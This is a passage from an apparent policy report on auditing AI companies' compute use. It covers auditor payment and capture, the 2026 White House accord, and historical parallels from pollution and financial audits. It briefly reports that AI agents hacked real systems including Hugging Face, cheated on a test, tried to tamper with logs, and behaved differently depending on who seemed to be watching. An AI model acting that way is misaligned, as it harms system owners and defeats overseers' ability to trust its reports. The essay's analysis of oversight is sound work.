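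Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A compute audit could have the same effect, because a company has to assemble a complete list of jobs before the auditor can sample from it.

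Auditors need someone to explain the records they receive. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people. He thinks giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

METR's longest assessment of Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute. The assessment resembles AAL-2 more than AAL-1, although it covered only one question.

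### Who pays the auditor

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Two METR employees and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The inquiry used about $400,000 worth of model credits that OpenAI provided for free (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). The credits alone were worth about as much as a whole AAL-1 audit.

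An auditor in this position depends on the company it is investigating. If OpenAI had refused the credits, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or examine less. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same inquiry, that OpenAI also defined the period in scope, 7 to 13 July. And the investigators analysed the evidence with a model from the family that had taken part in the attack. If that model tended to miss certain kinds of misconduct, the investigators might have missed them too.

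The findings were unflattering to OpenAI. Greenblatt reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours and later tried to tamper with logs. So there is no sign that the credits biased the report in OpenAI's favour, but outsiders can't tell what the investigators would have found with their own budget, more time and a different model.

A compute auditor could face all three problems if the company being audited offers free chip time for reruns, suggests which two weeks to examine, and provides the AI classifier that sorts research jobs from other work.

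#### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from industrial pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Of 473 plants in the study, the researchers randomly assigned 233 to a different system:

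1. Each plant received an auditor chosen at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was over the limit, and the plants responded by polluting less.

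The experiment tested all these changes together, so it can't show how much the central pool or random assignment would achieve alone. A compute regulator should probably copy all of them. AI companies could pay into a fund, the regulator could assign auditors at random, and a second team could repeat some of the auditors' checks. The second team would need an independent way to check the result, such as meter readings or reruns. Random assignment also requires a choice of auditors, which may not exist if only one or two organisations are qualified.

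#### Evidence from company accounts

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed as the auditor of Enron, an energy company whose accounts hid large debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. An auditor with such a client could lose both fees if it objects to the accounts.

Larger samples give less cause for alarm. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 financially distressed American companies and found no significant relationship between how much auditors earned from other services and their willingness to warn that a client might fail. They suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by pleasing a client.

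This is consistent with the Gujarat result, because all the American companies paid their own auditors, so the study could not show how auditors would have behaved if someone else had paid them. The study does suggest that penalties and reputation can partly compensate for a bad payment system. Brundage and colleagues require auditors to have several sources of revenue at AAL-2 and to be paid by someone other than the company they audit at AAL-3. The AAL-3 rule would have excluded OpenAI's credits if it also applied to payments in kind.

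### Freedom to publish

METR has worked with Anthropic under different terms. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, Anthropic could review and edit METR's text, and METR approved the final version. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. Earlier, METR (2026) published both its original review of a risk report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its assessment had changed.

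METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an eleven-week assessment whose terms allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The report opens with such a statement. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it included confidential information that could help other developers.

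The public could still read the conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, along with the uncertainty in that estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. But nobody outside could check how METR had weighed the evidence.

A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give them the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

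A statement about redactions is much better than silent editing, because readers know when a conclusion depends on evidence they can't see. METR also used one in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the company still decides what is confidential. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would still be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

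Compute audits should suffer less from this problem. An auditor can publish how many jobs it sampled, how many failed the check and how large an error it could have missed, without revealing any research. Total compute is more sensitive because competitors could use it to infer something about the company's plans. The contract could list the figures the auditor will publish regardless of the results, and the company would have to agree to the list before the audit began.

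### Skill, standards and liability

An audit of compute needs people who understand data centres, chips, accounting and AI research. Chiodo argues that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because the auditors can't examine work that none of them understands. Few organisations have staff with this range of expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialist subcontractors.

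Auditors also have to protect the secrets they receive. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes a failure at METR itself. An application that METR had built with an AI coding tool was exposed to the internet without a working login. An attacker stole a key from it and used METR's credits for three weeks. METR failed to notice because it routinely used large amounts of AI. Compute auditors need to find this kind of unexplained use in a company's logs, even when it blends into heavy normal use.

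Even a skilled auditor needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing AI safety audits before the science can support them. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra took part in METR's inquiry at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity.

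This objection is weaker for compute, because a training run either exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP or it didn't, provided the rules specify what to count. For allocation reports, a regulator must set the conversion ratios and define capabilities research before two competent auditors can be expected to agree.

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 813, at the end of August 2026. As Stan describes it, the bill would require the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. These organisations could test frontier AI models before release. Certification would help outsiders identify qualified evaluators. But skill at testing models does not imply skill at counting chip-hours, so California would need separate requirements for compute audits.

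Certification also matters because the state could revoke it if auditors are careless. Brundage and colleagues propose giving this power to an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. They also want auditors to be penalised for leaking a company's secrets and legally protected when they work in good faith.

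An auditor that could be sued for revealing too much but faced no penalty for wrongly approving a report would have good reason to reveal little and approve it, so the two rules need to be balanced. Severe penalties are not enough either. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, stopped auditing public companies after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm remained, and Enron's investors had already lost their money. Regular checks of auditors' work would be more likely to prevent a false report than a lawsuit afterwards.

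### Can auditors keep up and stay independent?

AI companies change their models and software constantly, so an auditor's finding can be out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous monitoring, with conclusions that expire when the company changes something important. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as who approves decisions, once or twice a year.

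The task of auditing compute changes more slowly than training methods do. Companies may invent a new method every month, but the chips stay in the same racks and auditors can still count hours on an H100 the same way. Auditors would mainly have to keep up with new kinds of chips and new uses that don't fit the existing categories.

Compute audits also avoid a problem that affects tests of models. Krywko reports that researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found that models behave slightly differently depending on who seems to be talking to them. Their answers tended to be more cautious with AI company staff, for instance. An auditor who tests a model may therefore see unusually good behaviour, whereas an electricity meter's reading doesn't depend on who checks it. The problem would return if the auditor relied on an AI model to classify the jobs.

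Capture is harder to avoid, because auditors learn most by working closely with the company. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo expects that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends.

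*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those employees, as METR has disclosed. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for accountants. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

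METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report, questioned whether the company had already crossed a warning threshold and said how much evidence was missing. A captured auditor would be unlikely to do all of that, but published criticism can't show whether friendly auditors left out something worse.

A second auditor with no ties to the first could provide better evidence. If both examined the same random sample of a company's computing jobs, a large difference between their results would reveal a mistake or undue leniency. This comparison is easier to make for compute than for questions of judgement, where two honest experts may disagree. The second audit resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and Brundage and colleagues include several independent teams at AAL-4. Cooling-off periods would also help by preventing auditors from going straight to work for companies they had just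 examined.

None of these measures addresses Gyges's point about revocable authority. A company that invites an auditor in can decline to renew the invitation after a critical report, which gives an auditor that wants to return an incentive to soften its criticism.

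## Why companies adopt verification voluntarily, and where that fails

*Voluntary adoption* means that a company accepts a check it could lawfully refuse and can lawfully stop. For example, it can decline to invite back an auditor who criticized it. Some companies commit themselves much further than others, and one way to compare them is by what each would have to do to withdraw.

| Degree | Example | What outsiders get | How the company gets out |
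|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | "We will train no model above 10²⁶ FLOP this year" | A stated intention | It rewrites the document |
| Published report | A regular split of compute by use, compiled by the company | The company's own figures | It skips an edition |
| Audited report | The same split, checked by an outside auditor | Figures that somebody else has tested | It ends the contract, and the auditor may say so in public |
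| Installed equipment | Network taps, or chips that record all their work | Evidence the company can't edit | It disconnects the taps, which the verifier notices at once, or replaces the chips |

Most of what AI companies have offered so far belongs in the first two rows. The allocation figures Anthropic published in September are a report, and its plan to let outsiders verify them is a promise.

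### What a company gains

For slowing AI development, the most important reason for companies to adopt verification voluntarily is to reassure rivals. Suppose two companies would each rather slow down together than race, but neither wants to slow down alone. Each company gets 3 points if both slow down, 2 if it races while the other slows, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows alone. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, its expected score is 3*p* if it slows and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Slowing is therefore better only if *p* is above one half. An audited report showing that the rival has already moved its chips to other work could raise *p* above that threshold.

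Dean and Larsen expect this effect from audited allocation reports. The reports would let competitors and the public trust a company's claim that it was slowing down, and as the evidence of danger grew, companies might start a "race to the top". The reports would have to be frequent because some proposals, as Lifland notes, are conditional, with a company slowing down only while, for example, its risk assessment comes out badly. One company might then slow down in a week when its rival doesn't, and the rival would need to see the reason quickly.

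Some companies would rather race whatever their rival does. If racing alone is worth 4 points instead of 2, and *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* from holding back. Seeing the rival's audited report won't change such a company's mind unless the rival can respond to a breach by speeding up again, or someone else can punish the breach. Nobody outside the companies knows which payoffs are closer to the truth, and the answer probably varies by company.

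Pressure from customers is a second reason for companies to adopt verification. Software companies routinely pay for outside security audits because large customers won't buy without them. Those customers are protecting their own data, but a hospital that buys an AI system has little private reason to care how much compute its supplier uses for research, since the risks fall mostly on other people. Governments are also large customers and could ask for audited compute figures in their contracts. Chip suppliers can apply the same pressure to their customers, as Nvidia did when it told overseas cloud companies to use its location tool.

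Companies also adopt checks early to influence later rules. Dean and Larsen argue that if companies have already built and tested a reporting process, a regulator can write a law around it faster, and the law will work better. The company also gains, because it already complies on the day the law starts while its competitors have to catch up. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* describes a strategy paper in which OpenAI goes further and calls for binding national rules, mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release and independent audits. The danger for the public is that the first company to design a report will choose categories it finds easy to satisfy, and the regulator will copy them.

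### The unraveling argument

Economists have a more optimistic theory, in which companies disclose even if they would prefer to keep quiet. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both presented it in 1981, for sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Five imaginary AI companies, A to E, spend 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent of their compute on safety. The public thinks more is better and knows these figures, but not which company has which. If a company doesn't disclose its figure, people assume it is the average for all the companies that stay silent.

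| Still silent | Average of the silent | Next to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 6% | A, with 10% |
| B, C, D, E | 5% | B, with 8% |
| C, D, E | 4% | C, with 6% |
| D, E | 3% | D, with 4% |
| E | 2% | Nobody |

Company A publishes its figure because people otherwise credit it with the average, 6 percent, when it deserves 10. That lowers the average of the rest, which gives B more to gain by publishing, and the others follow in turn until only E is silent. E gains nothing by its silence, since everyone can work out its figure. If this happened with compute, a regulator would hardly need to make disclosure compulsory.

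The argument holds only if disclosure is cheap, observers can verify it, and they notice which companies stay silent. Each condition can be tested on the same five companies.

#### Is disclosure cheap?

Suppose publishing hurts a company as much as losing 2.5 percentage points of reputation would. A gains 4 points by publishing and B gains 3, so both still do it. C would gain only 2, so it stays silent, as do D and E. The public then credits all three with 4 percent, which is too high for E and too low for C.

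Disclosing compute is cheap for a large developer, even with an audit. Secrecy is the greater concern, because competitors can infer something about a company's plans from its total compute. A company might therefore readily publish a percentage but resist publishing the total that readers need to interpret it.

#### Can observers verify it?

If nobody checks, E can publish 10 percent as easily as A can. People who realise this will ignore all the figures, so A has no reason to publish one.

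Auditors can improve on this, though perhaps not enough for the example. Dean and Larsen aimed for an error of about 6 percent. If that means 6 percentage points of a company's compute, E could report 8 percent without contradicting its auditor, and B, which really does spend 8 percent, could not prove that it differed from E. The five companies' figures are too close together for this check. It would work much better for research that makes models more capable, where a company might report 66 percent before it slowed down and 20 percent afterwards. It would also have to cover all the company's chips, because E could otherwise do its other work on hidden ones.

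#### Does anyone notice silence?

If the public keeps assuming 6 percent for every silent company, the process stops at the first or second step. A and B publish, C gains nothing by publishing, and D and E receive credit they haven't earned.

There is good evidence that people do react too mildly to silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who had to guess it. The first player gained more from higher guesses. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, as the theory predicts for the first few steps, but many guessers were not suspicious enough of hidden numbers. Guessers improved when they were repeatedly told the true number. Outsiders get almost no such feedback on AI compute, because they rarely learn the figure a silent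 company withheld.

Mathios (2000) studied American salad dressings before and after a law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings carried labels and most of the fattier ones did not. After it, sales of some of the fattiest dressings fell significantly, which suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

General public worry about AI gives no individual company a reason to publish its compute figures. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 percent of Americans feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Yet Epoch AI has no compute estimate for almost any leading model of the past year, and the developers have not visibly lost customers by withholding the figures.

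Sometimes observers don't know what a company has agreed to. The White House has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, but in August it had no plans to publish the details, which only a select group of companies would know (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The public can hardly draw conclusions from a company's decision not to take part if it doesn't know what taking part involves.

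The five-company example also assumes that everyone ranks the companies in the same order. Investors may want a developer to spend as much as possible on research that makes its models more capable, while regulators may want it to spend less. A company that publishes a low figure pleases regulators but alarms investors, so it may prefer to publish nothing.

For compute, unraveling therefore probably starts but stops early. The companies with the most flattering figures publish percentages, and the rest have little reason to follow.

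### The White House accord

A current example of voluntary adoption is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The text has fewer than 400 words (New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026). Microsoft, which develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign.

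webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems.
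3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the auditor's task as assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". None of the four layers mentions compute, so a company could keep every promise in the accord without telling its auditor how many chips it has or how large its last training run was.

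The four layers also don't include publication. The auditor reports to the company's board, so the public may learn that an audit took place without learning what it found. In the terms of the table at the start of this section, the accord is a promise to have an audit but not to publish the report.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no mechanism for holding a company liable. According to New Vision, the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that broke it, though he added that companies can't simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation grow louder. Amodei described the accord as "a start", and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework". The signatories wrote that it might make sense, over time, to turn these steps into law. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally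 binding' safety commitments*, the United States is keeping to self-regulation for now.

#### The December deadlines

The accord set no deadlines, but the White House published some after the government's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" convene the board committee that reviews its compliance.

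The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditors may also start work a month before there are any standards for them to check. If the board committee meets on schedule, it could easily be reviewing compliance before any auditor has tested anything.

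These deadlines concern the safety of models and the controls on them, and don't cover compute either. An auditor who investigates how a company monitors training might see some training logs, but nothing obliges the company to show that the logs are complete. The six companies have to write contracts with auditors this month anyway, so they could add compute at little cost by asking the auditor to confirm and publish the total H100-equivalent hours and the size of the largest training run. Nothing in the White House statement suggests that they will.

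The dates are still an improvement on the previous attempt. In July 2023 seven companies made safety commitments to President Biden, and eight more joined them that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord had made those earlier commitments, and they took more than three years to go from promising outside oversight to setting a date for hiring someone to provide it.

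### What happened in the chemical industry

Voluntary schemes in AI are too new to have a measurable record, but the chemical industry has run one since the 1980s. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public turned against chemical companies. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and safety that all its members had to adopt. In its first years the programme had neither outside audits nor explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

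In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether it worked. They used the US government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, which covers thousands of chemical plants, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. This gave them a measure of how clean or dirty a company was for its kind of work, which they could track over time for members and non-members.

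The companies that took part tended to be those that polluted more. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made them improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that members' plants emitted about 16 percent more toxic pollution than comparable plants of non-members.

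This is the reverse of unraveling. In the example with five companies, A goes first because publishing its figure shows that it is better than the others. Membership of Responsible Care didn't show that a company was better, since a dirty company could display the same logo as a clean one. Membership was worth most to companies with a bad reputation. Neither study is an experiment, and both rely on emissions figures that the plants reported themselves. Still, if members had under-reported more than others, their true record would be even worse, and non-members had no obvious reason to exaggerate their improvement.

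The accord has some of the same weaknesses as Responsible Care. Any company that signed can cite the accord, however weak its own controls are, and the companies themselves will meet to write the standards. But the accord does include an outside auditor, which Responsible Care at first did not.

#### A programme that did better

Outside audits seem to make voluntary standards more effective. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment. To be certified, a plant must set up a management system and have an external auditor examine it, both at the start and at regular intervals afterwards. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for each facility's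 earlier emissions and its record of obeying the law.

Potoski and Prakash don't regard the standard as strict. Auditors check the management system rather than the pollution itself, plants pay their own auditors, and nobody has to publish the audit. Some of the difference may also come from the kind of plant that applies. Barla (2007) found mixed results for certified paper mills in Quebec. So the comparison with Responsible Care suggests only that a voluntary programme is more likely to achieve something if it has regular outside audits and a certificate that companies can lose.

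The auditors in the White House accord will also check whether a system of controls is working. They will have no common standard, so six auditors could approve six quite different sets of controls, and there is no certificate that could be withdrawn.

### Promises that companies dropped

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to a new team that would work over four years on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, the team had broken up. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come near the 20 percent.

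Outsiders could not have detected the shortfall at the time, because OpenAI published no figures to compare with its promise. The promise was also ambiguous. If a company has 100 chips when it promises 20 percent and 1,000 chips four years later, 20 percent of the original chips is only 2 percent of the final number. An audited allocation report would have exposed the shortfall within weeks, and whoever drafted it would first have had to define what the 20 percent was a share of.

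Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with what the models could do. In February 2026, Anthropic openly replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unilateral commitment. Its main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that the science of testing had proved too uncertain to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help.

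In place of the pause, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks from its models, with outside review in some cases. The August 2026 report that METR criticised is one of these. Outsiders now get more information about the risks, but the company has committed to doing less about them.

Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep training. A company in the first game above would make the same argument if it put *p* below one half. If Anthropic is sincere, it should be willing to make a promise that depends on its rivals, even though it would not make an unconditional one. For instance, it could promise to keep capabilities research at 20 percent of its compute for as long as audited reports showed its main competitors doing the same. It would then have to slow down alone only until the next report appeared, at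 most.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Without audited reports, each company has to judge for itself what its competitors are doing, and it has a commercial interest in suspecting that their safeguards are weak.

A conditional promise also gives great influence to any company that refuses to join. If four companies agree to the 20 percent limit and a fifth refuses, the four have to choose between letting it overtake them and abandoning the limit. Both the employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei, in his plan for legislation, have turned to governments, which can compel such a company to take part.

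## Moving from voluntary to mandatory verification

Governments can compel a company that refuses to join a voluntary scheme, but only if their law leaves it no easy way out. A complete *mandate* has four parts:

- The *duty* is what the company must do, such as publish every two weeks how it divided its compute.
- The *standard* settles what counts as doing it properly, such as which conversion ratios to use for different chips.
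- The *outside check* lets somebody the company doesn't control find out whether it complied.
- The *penalty* is what the company loses if it didn't.

Suppose a law makes AI companies report what share of their compute goes to research but sets no standard for calculating it. The company described in the section on allocation reports, which has a mix of old and new chips, could lawfully report either 47 or 62 percent. If the law set a standard but required no outside check, the company could report 20 percent and nobody would know the figure was wrong. If the law had both but no penalty, the company could ignore the auditor's objections.

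Many laws lack one of these parts. California's SB 53, for example, has a penalty but doesn't require an outside auditor. Legislators may have good reason to leave the standard to a regulator, because AI changes faster than statutes do, or to postpone the outside check, because too few people are qualified to do it. Voluntary schemes have gaps too, though often different ones. The White House accord promises outside auditors but has no penalty.

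### The case for starting voluntarily

A legislature could write all four parts into law at once. The argument for trying a check voluntarily first is that early use exposes faults while they are still easy to fix, shows that companies can afford the check, and gives legislators a working process that they can make mandatory.

#### Finding faults early

Dean and Larsen's example report has one ambiguous row, the 2 percent for customer use that feeds training. In a pilot, somebody would ask what the row covers, and the company could correct the next edition. The same ambiguity in a statute would affect every company at once, and a company accused of misreporting could use it as a defence. Singer, Bateman and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious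 risks.

But pilots take time, which may be short. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI models can't yet build their successors without people but could become "capable of it in the near future". How much a delay matters depends on the mechanism. A company that reports every two weeks would produce 13 reports in six months, which should be enough to find most of the ambiguities. The estimate in the section on trust is that custom verification chips would take six to ten years, so a regulator that waited for a full voluntary trial of them would probably be too late.

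Pilots are also better at revealing honest mistakes than at revealing cheating, because a company that volunteers has little reason to cheat. To test whether a mechanism detects cheating, a pilot must include deliberate cheating, as in the sequence at the end of this section.

#### Showing that companies can bear the cost

Companies often object that a rule would ruin them, but this is harder to believe when one company already follows it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Its shares were up about 8 percent early on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors at least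 didn't rush to sell. However, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't show that a company could bear one that long.

A tolerable voluntary scheme may also weaken demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

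Six of the leading American AI companies signed the White House accord in September, which comes close to that condition. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that there were still no new laws two months later. The accord may have contributed to this, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had reported two weeks before the signing that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act.

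#### Leaving a process that a law can adopt

A regulator that adopts a tested process saves time but may also adopt choices the companies made for their own benefit. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls for regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The standard is the part most at risk, because each company would prefer the conversion ratio that makes its research look smaller. The regulator can reduce this risk by setting the ratios itself and letting smaller companies, auditors and critics propose changes to the categories.

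### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, applied the term to the AI legislation plan that Amodei published on 30 November. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks objected that the rules would bring "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

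Sacks is right that fixed costs burden small developers more than large ones. At $2 per GPU-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $138 million in chip time, so a $1 million audit would add 0.7 percent to the cost. For a startup that spends $2 million on a model, the same audit would add 50 percent.

One reply is that the startup wouldn't need an audit. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier. Another reply, which VandeHei and Allen attribute to safety advocates, is that small models are risky too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. The two replies conflict, since exempting small developers leaves out the models that worry the advocates. The conflict is mild for compute checks, because a company with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.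 A law could therefore exempt it from audits without missing a large training run.

Amodei also argues that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and that obeying the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company seeking protection would usually want the opposite on both points. This makes capture a less likely motive, though it doesn't disprove Sacks's charge.

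Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability, meaning lawsuits by people a product has harmed, to a system of official approval. The article adds that strict European liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation.

Liability alone would work badly for compute. A hidden training run may injure nobody for months, so at first no one has grounds to sue the developer. If the model later causes harm, the victim's lawyers will want to know how the company trained it, but they can't count on finding good records unless a rule required the company to keep them.

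### Company audits before and after 1933

Most large American companies had their accounts audited before any federal law required it. Benston (1973), in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market*, found that certified public accountants audited 82 percent of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926 and 94 percent in 1934. But companies chose what to reveal, and 38 percent of them still did not disclose their sales just before the 1934 law. When disclosure has a cost, the unraveling argument predicts roughly this pattern, in which most companies publish something but a large minority withhold a figure that investors would like to see.

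A financial disaster triggered mandatory audits. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by 89 percent between September 1929 and July 1932. After the Swedish financier Ivar Kreuger died in March 1932, accountants discovered that his companies, whose securities many Americans owned, had been reporting assets that did not exist. In January 1933 the New York Stock Exchange announced that companies applying for a listing from July onwards would need an independent audit.

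Congress then passed two laws that together supplied all four parts of a mandate. The Securities Act of May 1933 required companies selling new securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of June 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required regular reports from companies already listed on an exchange. The SEC could set accounting standards, investors could sue accountants who certified false figures, and people who deliberately lied could go to prison.

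Voluntary practice clearly helped. The 1933 Act took only two months from President Roosevelt's request to his signature. Some senators considered using government auditors, but Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, answered "Our conscience" when one senator asked who audited the accountants, and told the senators that an existing profession could do the job.

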